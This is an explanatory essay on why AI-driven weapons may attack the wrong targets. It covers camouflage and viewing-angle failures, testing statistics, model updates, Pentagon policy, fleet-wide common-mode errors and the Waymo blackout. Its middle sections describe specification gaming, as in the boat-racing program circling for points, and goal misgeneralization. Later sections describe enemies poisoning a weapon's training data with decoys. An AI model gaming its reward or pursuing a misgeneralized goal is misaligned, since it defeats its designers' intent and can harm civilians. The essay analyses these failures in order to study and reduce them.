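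An army would more often lack pictures of a few vehicle types from a given angle than of every type, and the network is worse at recognising the missing types when only a few are missing. At a gap of 45 degrees, it recognised a vehicle type 22.4 percent of the time if it had seen no types from the new angle. If it had seen the 30 other types from that angle, its accuracy on the missing ones fell to 9.0 percent, and it labelled 89.5 percent of their images as one of those 30. Shaya's explanation is that the network had learned to treat the angle itself as a clue. It scored 69 percent on the types it had seen from that angle, so a user might well have trusted it.

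If a weapon's training set contains images of enemy lorries from above but ambulances only from the side, the weapon may mistake an ambulance seen from above for an enemy lorry. Shaya calls such mistakes "confident", though he published accuracy figures but no confidence scores.

Similar failures occur with ordinary cameras. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on vehicles camouflaged with branches, nets and special covers. Its score, which combines finding a vehicle with naming it correctly, fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100. The photographs were close-ups from the ground in which the vehicles stayed plainly visible, so the detector's errors were mostly in naming them. Detecting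 vehicles from a drone high above would be a different and possibly harder problem.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, another TNO team (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model on real footage from Ukraine, using 289 vehicle images cut from three online videos. The model was right 81 percent of the time on one video, 88 percent on another and 45 percent on the third. The sample is small, and nobody had trained the model specially for the task, but an operator who had tested it only on the first two videos would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on the third.

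Extra training can raise a model's test accuracy but do little for its accuracy on the battlefield. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) further trained an image model on clear pictures of 18 military vehicle types, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6 to 88.0 percent. They also tested the model on pictures covered with increasing amounts of artificial snow. Averaged over all amounts of snow, the model kept 54 percent of its clear-picture accuracy before the extra training and 36 percent after it. Multiplying these shares by the matching clear-picture accuracies gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 percent before the extra training and 32 percent after it.

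A weapon could hold its fire when its confidence score is low, which would make poor accuracy much less dangerous. This safeguard works some of the time, but it can fail in unfamiliar conditions, when it is needed most. It worked in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026), where a civilian system declined to classify 2.4 percent of minivans in familiar conditions and 25 percent in unfamiliar ones. But *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that classifiers with the option to decline became "over-confidently wrong" as conditions moved further from training. A mathematical analysis in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) also found that average confidence tends to overstate a radar detector's performance after such a shift.

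Not all of these errors would lead to a wrongful attack. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. A drone that overlooks a camouflaged tank doesn't do its job, but it doesn't attack the wrong thing either. Confusing two types of tank is more serious because one may be friendly.

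### A high score for the wrong reason

Specification gaming begins when designers substitute a measurable proxy, R′, for their true objective, R. They can hardly avoid this, because a computer cannot measure R directly. Training then adjusts the weights to raise R′ without using R in the calculation, so it will reinforce behaviour that raises R′ even when that behaviour does not serve R.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a well-known example in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). They trained a program to play a boat-racing game by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to favour those that earn more points. The true objective was to finish the race quickly. The proxy was the game's score, which rewarded hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles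 to hit them. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the program scored on average about 20 percent higher than human players.

Something similar happens in target recognition. The true objective is to recognise the vehicle, and the proxy is to label each picture in the collection correctly. Shaya blanked out the vehicles and trained networks on what was left. On the newer collection, with 40 types, a network named the missing vehicle correctly 63.3 percent of the time. On an older collection of ten military vehicle types, which researchers have used for more than 25 years, a network was right 73.3 percent of the time using only a thin frame of ground around the edge of each image. Networks that receive the whole image score about 99 percent on that collection, but that score doesn't show how much of their accuracy comes from the ground.

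Some researchers call this shortcut learning and keep "specification gaming" for systems that choose actions. The two are similar, because in shortcut learning the network also meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Shortcut learning also makes distribution shift worse. In the new settings, the network did better when it received only the vehicle (30.8 percent) than the whole picture (22.8 percent), so the background was misleading it. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more than one pretrained on ordinary photographs.

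Suppose engineers photograph tanks on a muddy training ground and lorries on tarmac. The model can label the pictures correctly by telling mud from road. It passes the test because the test pictures come from the same two places, and the engineers install it in a drone. It then gives a tractor in a muddy field a score of 0.95 for "tank". Testing it on more pictures from those two places would not have revealed the problem.

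A weapon that learned to choose its own actions could go wrong more dramatically. Colijn and Podar imagine a system that earns points for reducing the sound of gunfire, and so attacks building sites and fireworks. This could happen in principle, but only if a designer let a model trained to earn points choose the targets. If the model only identifies objects and a written rule determines what the drone attacks, the model doesn't choose targets.

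### The right skill with the wrong aim

Better scoring does not prevent goal misgeneralization, which can occur even when the score measures exactly what the designers want. Rohin Shah, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at DeepMind demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) with a simple grid game. A program earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one each time a monster attacked it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one attacking monster. The best strategy was to collect shields while monsters were around and apples once they were gone.

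The researchers trained one program on games of 25 steps and then tested it on games of 200. Monsters were nearly always present during the first 25 steps, so a program that collected shields regardless of danger did almost as well in training as one that collected them only for protection. In the longer games, the monsters disappeared, but the program kept collecting shields. It could still find its way around and pick things up, but it no longer did what the researchers intended, and it gathered fewer apples than a program trained on long games.

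A patrol drone could acquire a fault like this if engineers trained it in simulated five-minute fights, with points for keeping a convoy safe. Nearly everything that approaches the convoy in these fights is an attacker, so a model that destroys whatever approaches scores almost perfectly. If the army then sends the drone out for three days, most of what approaches will be farmers and delivery vans. The drone will find, follow and hit them as skillfully as it hit attackers in training, even if it can tell a van from a tank. In a three-day simulation, the drone's score would have exposed the fault, whereas the boat's score went up.

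After a failure, it is hard to tell which fault caused it. Colijn and Podar illustrate goal misgeneralization with a surveillance drone that starts following aid convoys. The drone may have learned to follow any group of vehicles, or it may have misclassified the lorries. Engineers could find out by testing whether it still follows convoys that it classifies correctly. Goal misgeneralization is currently the least supported of the three explanations for wrongful attacks, because the evidence for it comes from games and simulations and few known weapons let a learned model decide what to pursue.

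### What self-driving cars have shown

Armies rarely publish the failures of their learned systems, but in the United States companies must report crashes of self-driving cars. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, used those reports in Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*. She sorted the crashes in California in 2023 by cause:

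| Cause | Share of crashes |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

A false detection here makes the car brake hard for something that isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it. Cummings infers these phantom obstacles largely from the fact that half of the cars' crashes were rear-end hits by other vehicles, compared with about 30 percent of crashes between human drivers. Some of those collisions would have happened anyway, and some may reflect cautious braking for real obstacles. These percentages also don't show whether the cars crash more often than people do.

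The developers had expected only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17 percent of the crashes. The other 83 percent came from kinds of failure that became apparent only once the cars were on public roads, after years of development and billions of dollars in spending.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows how such a failure unfolds. A human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car made by Cruise. The Cruise car detected her and braked but still hit her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Its accelerometers had registered a collision just after its camera detected her, but the software did not connect the two. Pulling over is normally safe after a crash, but the designers had apparently not allowed for a person under the car.

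Cummings expects weapons to have the same weaknesses as self-driving cars. The comparison is strongest for perception, because cars and weapons use closely related vision models. A false detection is more dangerous in a weapon because the weapon may fire, whereas a car would brake.

Self-driving cars and autonomous weapons also differ in some ways. The cars rely on remote staff to interpret difficult scenes or take over the driving. Cummings argues that weapons move too fast for this kind of supervision, which is true of a gun shooting at incoming missiles but not of a drone that circles over a field for an hour. Such a drone can also usually choose the safe option of not attacking, while a car in traffic often has no safe option. But cars drive the same streets every day and generate a steady supply of reports, while a weapon's first real battle may be against an enemy trying to deceive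 it. Cummings also notes that most AI in weapons still follows written rules, so the comparison applies mainly to the weapons that armies are now developing.

### Are these just ordinary defects?

To a large extent, these are the normal faults of a new machine, which testers find and engineers fix. Stein and colleagues used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of their training photographs, and the detector's score on camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering about 44 percent of the loss. Its score on vehicles without camouflage stayed the same. Shaya proposes a simpler fix for radar. The system already has its viewing angle, so it could refer an image to a human analyst whenever the nearest training picture of any candidate vehicle is too far from that angle. In the DeepMind game, longer training games largely fixed the preference for shields.

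All these repairs depended on someone knowing in advance what would change. Stein and colleagues, for example, added camouflage because they were already thinking about it. In battle, the important change may be one nobody thought of, and an enemy who learns which disguises a weapon can cope with will look for others. A repair can also fail against a change similar to the one it was made for. The artificial camouflage that worked best overall did not help against covers designed to hide a vehicle from several kinds of sensor, where the score fell from 75.4 to 70.9, possibly by chance.

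Alblas and colleagues point out that a model could face a practically unlimited number of pictures, so testers have to judge it from a finite sample. They tried using other AI models to sort a classifier's errors into groups that a person could understand, such as mistakes made in snow. The method picked out artificial damage in pictures of dogs, but its results were less clear on military vehicles, and they did not think it was ready to replace human testers.

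Cummings would allow AI in weapons but wants governments to build physical test ranges for it, because developers discovered the worst failures of self-driving cars on real roads and not in simulation. Test ranges would help, but those failures appeared only after the cars had spent a long time on public streets, and no army can rehearse a war at that scale. The faults in these weapons can fairly be called ordinary defects, given where they come from, but testers may still miss them before the weapons are used.

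### How often people get it wrong

People also attack the wrong things, so a fair judgement needs error rates for both on the same task. Deza, Surana and Eckstein (2019), in *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search*, made a direct comparison. They asked 120 people to find individuals holding weapons in computer-generated outdoor scenes, each with 20 figures of whom at most three were armed. A trained detector did the same. The measure was detectability:

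d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a distance along a bell curve, so d′ rises when an observer finds more armed people or wrongly marks fewer unarmed ones. On the smallest and hardest figures, the detector had a d′ of 2.78, while the better observers averaged 2.84 and the weaker ones 2.42. The better observers' small lead over the detector is partly a result of how the researchers grouped people, which was by whether they beat the detector's hit rate.

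Neither the detector nor the human observers were accurate enough to be trusted to decide whom to shoot. The detector's figures correspond to finding about 79 percent of the armed people and wrongly marking about 2.5 percent of the unarmed. With some 19 unarmed people in a typical scene, it would mark about one wrong target in every two scenes. The better observers would have marked slightly more wrong targets. People raised fewer false alarms when they could see the detector's suggestions, which is an argument for using the two together.

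Figures from the US military show a clearer advantage for people. They concern Maven, a system that identifies possible targets in images and other intelligence. According to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. The Air Force Times report gives no figure for analysts in those conditions, so the gap could have widened or narrowed. The data are also at least two years old.

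People probably cope better than AI with unfamiliar conditions, though their advantage is shrinking. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) tested both on pictures of rotated objects. People with unlimited time were right 98.9 percent of the time. Most of the models did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones, but Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 97.7 percent. Everyday objects in still pictures are much easier to recognize than a half-hidden vehicle in smoke. None of these comparisons measured people and machines together on military targets after the conditions had changed.

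Human errors also remain when a machine takes over the last step. On 28 February 2026, an American missile struck a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood next to a naval base and had once been inside its walls. Air Force Times reported that former military officials blamed people who had supplied out-of-date information to Maven, but the Pentagon had given no official explanation at the time. An autonomous weapon would depend on people in the same way, for the pictures it trains on and the areas it may attack, so their mistakes would add to its own.

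## Weapons that change after they have been tested

The faults described so far were already in the model when the weapon left the workshop, but a weapon that learns in service can pick up new ones after testing. In her University of Oxford essay, Roff argued that engineers cannot adequately test a learning weapon because it keeps changing, and that nobody knows how fast or in which direction it would change in a complicated environment.

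She had in mind a weapon that retrains itself while it operates, which no army seems to field yet. Updates sent from a base are a more ordinary way to change a weapon's behaviour after approval, and they raise a milder version of the same problem.

### Learning on the weapon itself

A weapon that trains on board has plenty of pictures from its own camera but no labels. People marked each picture as a tank or a tractor in the workshop, but nobody does this in the air, so the software needs a substitute for their labels.

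One common substitute is the model's own answer. When a score is high enough, the software treats the answer as correct and trains the model on it. Suppose the model gives a snow-covered tractor a score of 0.92 for "tank". The software labels the picture a tank and adjusts the model's weights so that similar pictures score higher. Other snow-covered tractors, which used to score 0.85 and were safe under a rule that orders an attack above 0.9, now score above 0.9 too. This method, called self-training, can work well when most of the confident answers are correct. But confidence is least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where an army would most want its weapons to learn.

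The other substitute is a score for results. Colijn and Podar imagine a self-adapting weapon that learns to favour targets it rates as important to the enemy's supplies, then attacks civilian bridges and power plants. Like their gunfire example, this could happen only if a designer let the learned part of the weapon choose its targets. Without that design choice, on-board training can change which objects the weapon classifies as tanks, but it cannot give the weapon a new goal.

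Training time used to be a serious obstacle. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) noted in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that the best models of the time took days to train on huge datasets, which was too slow for rapid updates. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero took about 40 days and 29 million games against itself. But engineers can keep most of a trained network and adjust only a small part of it, and a self-training step like the one with the tractor needs only one picture. Small adjustments are therefore much more plausible in battle than full retraining, and enough of them can still add up to a large change.

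### Pooling what the fleet records

Weapons can also send their recordings to a central computer, which trains one new model and sends it back to all of them. If the radio links are too slow for video, each weapon can compute its own training step and send only the resulting change in its weights. The central computer then averages the changes from all K weapons:

w(new) = w + (1/K) Σ Δ(k)

Here Δ(k) is the change that weapon k proposes. Engineers call this method federated learning. Averaging the changes reduces the effect of any one drone's unusual experience, but nobody at the centre sees the pictures, so nobody there can notice a tractor among the pictures of tanks.

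A large pool can still be badly skewed, because drones fly where commanders expect to find the enemy. The effect on a model's scores can be large even if every label is correct. For a well-trained model that knows only tanks and tractors, the score for "tank" comes close to

s = r·o / (1 + r·o)

where o is the number of tanks per tractor in the training pictures, and r measures how much more the picture looks like a tank than a tractor. Take a blurred vehicle with r = 2. If the original collection had equal numbers of tanks and tractors, o is 1 and the score is 0.67, so the drone holds its fire. Now the army retrains the model on footage from the front, where there are nine tanks for every tractor. The same blurred picture gets a score of 0.95, and the drone attacks. If the army sends this drone to farmland with nine tractors for every tank, the true chance that the vehicle is a tank is about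 18 percent. (These numbers are invented too, but the formula is standard probability.)

Engineers can correct for the skew if they know the mix of vehicles where the weapon will fly, but they may not. One-way attack drones make the problem worse because their recordings end on impact, so the pool holds many pictures of things the model classified as tanks and few that show what those things were.

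### Retraining at a base

When engineers retrain a model themselves, they can choose the training data. They might combine the fleet's footage with intelligence photographs and artificial images, have people check the labels, and compare the new model with the old one before any weapon receives it. This gives them the best chance of noticing if the model has learned something harmful, though hurried labelling introduces new mistakes.

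It also doesn't prevent forgetting. A training step reduces the error on the pictures in front of the model, and the same weights that recognise a new vehicle also help to recognise the old ones. If engineers train only on this winter's tanks, nothing in the calculation protects what the model knew about ambulances in summer. The usual remedy is to mix old pictures in with the new, so that the program reduces

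L = L(new) + λ L(old)

where λ (lambda) sets how much the old errors count. This works for skills that someone remembered to include. Other skills can suffer, as in Shaya's radar experiment, where pictures of some vehicle types from a new angle made the network worse at recognising the remaining types from that angle. Anyone who checked only the added types would have judged the extra training a success.

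### Lessons from the enemy

An opponent who knows that a weapon learns from what it sees has a reason to mislead it. Feldman and colleagues took a warning from computer security, where defenders use learned models to spot intrusions. They wrote that the more adaptable such a model is, the more open it is to an attacker who feeds it misleading examples. Roff had the same worry about weapons that constantly need new sensor data.

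She also described a DARPA project that used mathematical methods to produce code that intruders could not take over. Such code would keep an enemy out of the weapon's computer, but it would not stop a decoy in a field, which the weapon sees through its camera like everything else it is meant to look at. On-board training is the most exposed to decoys because no person checks the footage before the weapon learns from it. When training happens at a base, people can compare footage with other evidence and discard what looks wrong, but if they miss a decoy, the whole fleet receives the false lesson.

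A wrongful attack caused by planted data would be deliberate, so it is sabotage. Skewed footage and forgetting can happen without an enemy, so they fit the idea of an unintended failure better. They can make many weapons worse at telling a tractor from a tank, but they don't enable those weapons to coordinate or cause them to ignore an order to stop.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers can only show that a weapon's chance of making a wrongful attack is probably below some figure, never that it is zero. If the figure is low, they need a great many trials.

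Let p be the chance of a wrongful attack in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually ask how large p could be before a clean record became a lucky accident, with less than a 5 percent chance of happening. That means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so

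p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the weapon fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. To say "less than once in 100,000" with the same confidence, they need 300,000 trials without a failure. If the weapon fails once, they need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000 to support the first claim, because one failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials.

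Even these figures overstate how much the tests show. Flying past the same thirty vehicles a hundred times on one range in one dry week gives far less information than 3,000 independent trials. The result also applies only to encounters like those in the test, and a battle may involve a different mix.

### What an update does to the old evidence

Suppose a model has passed 3,000 trials and engineers then replace it. They do not have to throw the record away, but its value depends on how much the new model differs from the old one. Let d be the share of encounters in which the two models make different decisions. The new model can fail only where the old one also failed or where the decision has changed, so its failure rate p′ obeys

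p′ ≤ p + d

If the update changes 2 percent of decisions, the old trials guarantee only that the new model fails less than about 2.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for the old model. The new model may well be better, but the old trials cannot show it.

Engineers can win much of this back cheaply. They run both models on 100,000 recorded scenes and pull out the 2,000 in which the decisions differ. If people examine all 2,000 and find no wrongful attack, the 3/n rule puts the failure rate among changed decisions below 0.15 percent. Only 2 percent of decisions changed, so the update adds at most 0.003 percentage points to the overall rate. The guarantee is back to roughly one in 1,000 without a single new flight. (Each of the two limits holds with 95 percent confidence, so both together hold with at least 90.)

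Comparing versions in this way is a form of regression testing, in which engineers rerun old cases after every change to check whether anything that used to work has broken. It is good at catching forgetting if the cases cover the forgotten skill. It becomes less informative if engineers keep adjusting a model until it passes the same cases, because the model may then perform better on those cases than in real use. A larger problem is that armies update their models because the battlefield has changed. The old trials and the recorded scenes both predate that change, so the calculation is less reliable the more the battlefield has changed.

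Simulation can supply scenes that nobody has recorded, such as an ambulance beside a tank. Engineers can run thousands of encounters overnight, and unlike in recorded video, the drone's movements change what it sees next. But a simulator contains only what its builders thought of, which is why the crashes in Cummings's study of self-driving cars surprised the developers.

A weapon that trains on board has no finished model to test. Engineers can instead test the learning procedure by running many simulated campaigns and examining the resulting models. They can also make each weapon start every flight with the approved weights, or cap how far the weights may move. A cap gives limited protection, because a tiny change in the weights can raise a score from 0.899 to 0.901, which is enough to cross a threshold of 0.9.

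Even a better model can cause trouble, because a crew that has learned when to distrust the old model may trust the new one in situations where it is unreliable. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons lists faulty interaction between people and machines as a possible cause of failure.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testers to check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask an operator for further input. Designers must also give people a way to switch off a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour.

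According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress, the directive requires a system to be tested and evaluated again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. The tests must show that the system still has its safety features and still works as intended. Read strictly, this rule would make continuous on-board training close to impossible, because every training step changes the model. But a designer could argue that a small shift in the weights is not a new operating state. The directive sets no minimum number of trials, so officials must judge how much retesting an update needs.

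Senior officials must approve most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, but since the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year the department has had to tell Congress about each waiver.

The directive dates from 2012 and had its first major revision in January 2023, according to Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. No new version appears to have become public by early October 2026, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

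Trump's memorandum pushes the revision in two directions by ordering the armed forces to adopt AI faster and remove unnecessary barriers, while also requiring AI systems to be robust. It defines robustness as maintaining performance even outside a system's intended operating conditions, which is a demanding standard for a learned model. No company may materially modify an AI system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could not quietly send new weights to a fleet. Officials had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing AI in national security.

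### Would armies simply freeze their models?

A sceptic could answer that none of this matters much, because a sensible army will freeze its models and test them properly. The retesting rule encourages this, and commanders like weapons that behave the same way every time. There is also no known weapon that trains on board.

Freezing a weapon's model prevents it from learning something false, but the model gets worse as the world changes and some of what it learned stops being true. Colijn and Podar give the example of soldiers who change their uniforms during a long war. Feldman and colleagues add that an enemy who obtains a model can study its weaknesses at leisure, so they recommend that armies regularly modify or rebuild their models.

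An outdated model could perform badly in Ukraine. Matviyuk says camouflage already defeats automatic targeting there more often than not, and the image model that TNO tested did far worse on one video from the war than on the other two. Results like these give engineers good reason to retrain their models often, but they don't show how often Ukrainian teams do so, how they test a new model, or whether a hurried update has ever caused a wrongful attack. Because a pilot there usually still picks the target, a bad update would mostly lead to missed targets, although if the tracker jumped to a nearby vehicle, the weapon could still kill the wrong people.

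The United States is under similar pressure, though it isn't fighting that war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced the new command for autonomous warfare on 30 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Project Agincourt, a plan he signed the same day, calls for a new way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

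Two days earlier, Hegseth had signed a memo on defences against drones that shows what faster approval means in practice. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials are to grant interim approvals when tests point to low or manageable risk, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The services may not repeat a safety review unless "a material change creates new risk". The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, limits this ban on repeat reviews to the same system, configuration and use case.

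Much of this is reasonable, since delays get people killed when enemy drones are overhead and repeating an identical review protects nobody. But for a system with a learned model, somebody has to decide whether new weights are a new configuration or a material change, even when the hardware, written rules and product name stay the same. Based on the p + d calculation, a sensible test would be to measure how many decisions the update changes before deciding how much of the review to repeat.

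An army could compromise between freezing one model and updating it constantly by preparing several frozen models, one tested for snow, one for towns and one for woodland, and letting the operator choose. Feldman and colleagues describe a similar practice on Aegis warships. Before a deployment, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission and draws up packages of automatic behaviour, which the captain can later switch on. With learned models, a human would likewise decide every change, but the enemy might still create conditions for which nobody had prepared a model.

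An army that does keep updating its weapons will have limited time to test each new model. If one live trial takes ten minutes, ten test ranges working day and night can complete 3,000 trials in about two days and 300,000 in about seven months. Weekly updates therefore leave enough time to show that a model fails less than once in 1,000 encounters, but not less than once in 100,000. At one failure in 1,000, a fleet that meets 10,000 vehicles and people a week would make about ten wrongful attacks before the next update.

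## One fault in a thousand weapons

Ten wrongful attacks a week is an average, so the attacks could happen one at a time or all on the same morning. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail at once from a shared cause. Weapons that run the same frozen model are vulnerable to this because they share its errors. If the model mistakes snow-covered tractors for tanks and snow falls on a whole province, hundreds of drones may attack tractors within the same hour. People on the ground would probably think the attack was coordinated, even though the drones hadn't communicated with each other.

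### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones on each mission, and each drone makes at most one wrongful attack. In one version of the fleet, each drone errs with probability 0.001, and its errors have nothing to do with the errors of the others. The chance of exactly k wrongful attacks is then

P(k) = C(1000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(1000 − k)

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick k drones out of 1,000. The expected number is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Adding up the chances for every k from 10 upwards gives about 0.00000011, so ten or more wrongful attacks occur about once in nine million missions.

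Now suppose the drones err only in snow. Snow falls on a mission with probability 0.002 and covers the whole area, and each drone then errs with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The expected number of wrongful attacks per mission is again 1 (0.002 × 1,000 × 0.5). But when it snows, about 500 drones attack the wrong thing, and the chance of fewer than ten doing so is practically zero. Ten or more wrongful attacks therefore happen as often as snow does, about once in 500 missions.

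| | Unrelated errors | Errors only in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful attacks per mission | 1 | 1 |
| Missions with no wrongful attack | 37% | 99.8% |
| Ten or more wrongful attacks | 1 in 9 million missions | 1 in 500 missions |
| If one drone errs, chance that any other given drone errs too | 0.1% | 50% |

The fleet that fails in snow looks safer for a long time. It has an 82 percent chance of completing 100 missions without an error, while the fleet with unrelated errors would have at least one error on about 63 of those missions. Flying more drones per mission doesn't help testers find the snow fault, because even a thousand drones flown on a clear day aren't tested in snow. By the 3/n rule, testers who don't think of trying snow would need about 1,500 missions, each with its own weather, for a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once.

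The example assumes that all the drones fly in the same weather, that each finds something to mistake for a tank, and that only snow causes errors. Real fleets spread over several fronts, and some of their errors will be unrelated. But mass failures become far more common even if only a small share of the errors has a common cause. If snow causes only a tenth of the expected errors, because it falls on one mission in 5,000, ten or more errors still occur together about once in 5,000 missions. That is 1,800 times as often as if all the errors were unrelated.

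A mass failure like this is not an uprising, because the weapons don't act together. Investigators could test this by replaying each drone's recordings through the model on a workshop computer. If the model makes the same mistake with no other drone present, communication between drones isn't needed to explain it.

### Why shared errors do more harm

The human rights scholar James Dawes (2022), in *UN fails to agree on 'killer robot' ban*, compared a human error to mailing a letter and an algorithm's error to tweeting. He accepted that people misidentify targets too, but he worried about the "scale, scope and speed" of weapons that run one targeting algorithm across a whole continent. Their errors might make mistaken strikes by individual people look like a rounding error. He added that an algorithm can make errors on this scale while working as designed. Amazon's tool for ranking job applicants,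 for example, systematically gave women lower scores. The makers of such systems often don't know why the systems err, so they don't know how to correct them.

The snow example supports Dawes's main point, since the two fleets make equally many errors on average but only one can make 500 in a day. He overstates other points. A model used across a continent repeats a mistake only where the conditions that cause it occur, so snow in one province does not affect drones over a desert. He also wrote that autonomous weapons by definition have no operator who can step in, but the American definition includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. His warning that errors could eliminate whole cities seems to depend on armies equipping autonomous systems with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is a separate decision from giving them all the same software.

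Scharre argued that humans err in different ways, so thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same time. This protection is weaker when people share training or information. The Patriot crews of 2003 had all learned to trust the computer, and one out-of-date map can mislead everyone who uses it.

He therefore wanted armies to consider the damage potential of all the weapons of one type in operation, not just of a single weapon. The idea can be written roughly as

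harm = N × s × r × T

where N is the number of weapons in operation, s the share that the fault affects, r the number of wrongful attacks each affected weapon makes per hour, and T the time in hours before people correct the fault or the weapons run out of ammunition. If a fault affects half of 1,000 drones and each makes one wrongful attack every two hours, the fleet makes 250 an hour. Stopping it after twelve minutes limits the harm to 50 wrongful attacks, but after four hours there have been 1,000.

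T includes the time to notice the fault, work out what to do and get an order to the weapons. Scharre pointed out that even an attentive supervisor may notice a failure only after it has begun.

Scharre also gave a military example of a shared fault. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the International Date Line. Testing had not revealed the fault. By Scharre's account, the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft.

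### Waymo's cars in the blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's self-driving taxis stopped at junctions or in the middle of them.

The cars had read the lights correctly. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes they also wait for a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for confirmation eventually arrived faster than people could answer them.

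Waymo employed 70 remote assistants for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Suppose each assistant answers one request a minute, so that together they can handle 70. If 60 requests arrive each minute, nobody waits long, but if 80 arrive, the queue grows by ten every minute and reaches 600 cars after an hour. These rates are invented, but any queue grows this way once demand exceeds capacity. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, which may have added to the delays.

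Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that some signals had failed by noon, but that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. Requests rose sharply at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. According to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026), Waymo's chief executive texted the mayor at 8:24 pm that all the reported locations had been cleared before 7 pm. Service resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

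Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and more than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself. Some cars stopped more than once, according to The Voice of San Francisco. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops rather than cars.

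According to SFCTA, at least three of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

A test with one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because the cars failed only when many of them needed the same few people. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so particular cars might have to be freed first to clear the streets. One car's stop could therefore prolong another's even if the two never communicated.

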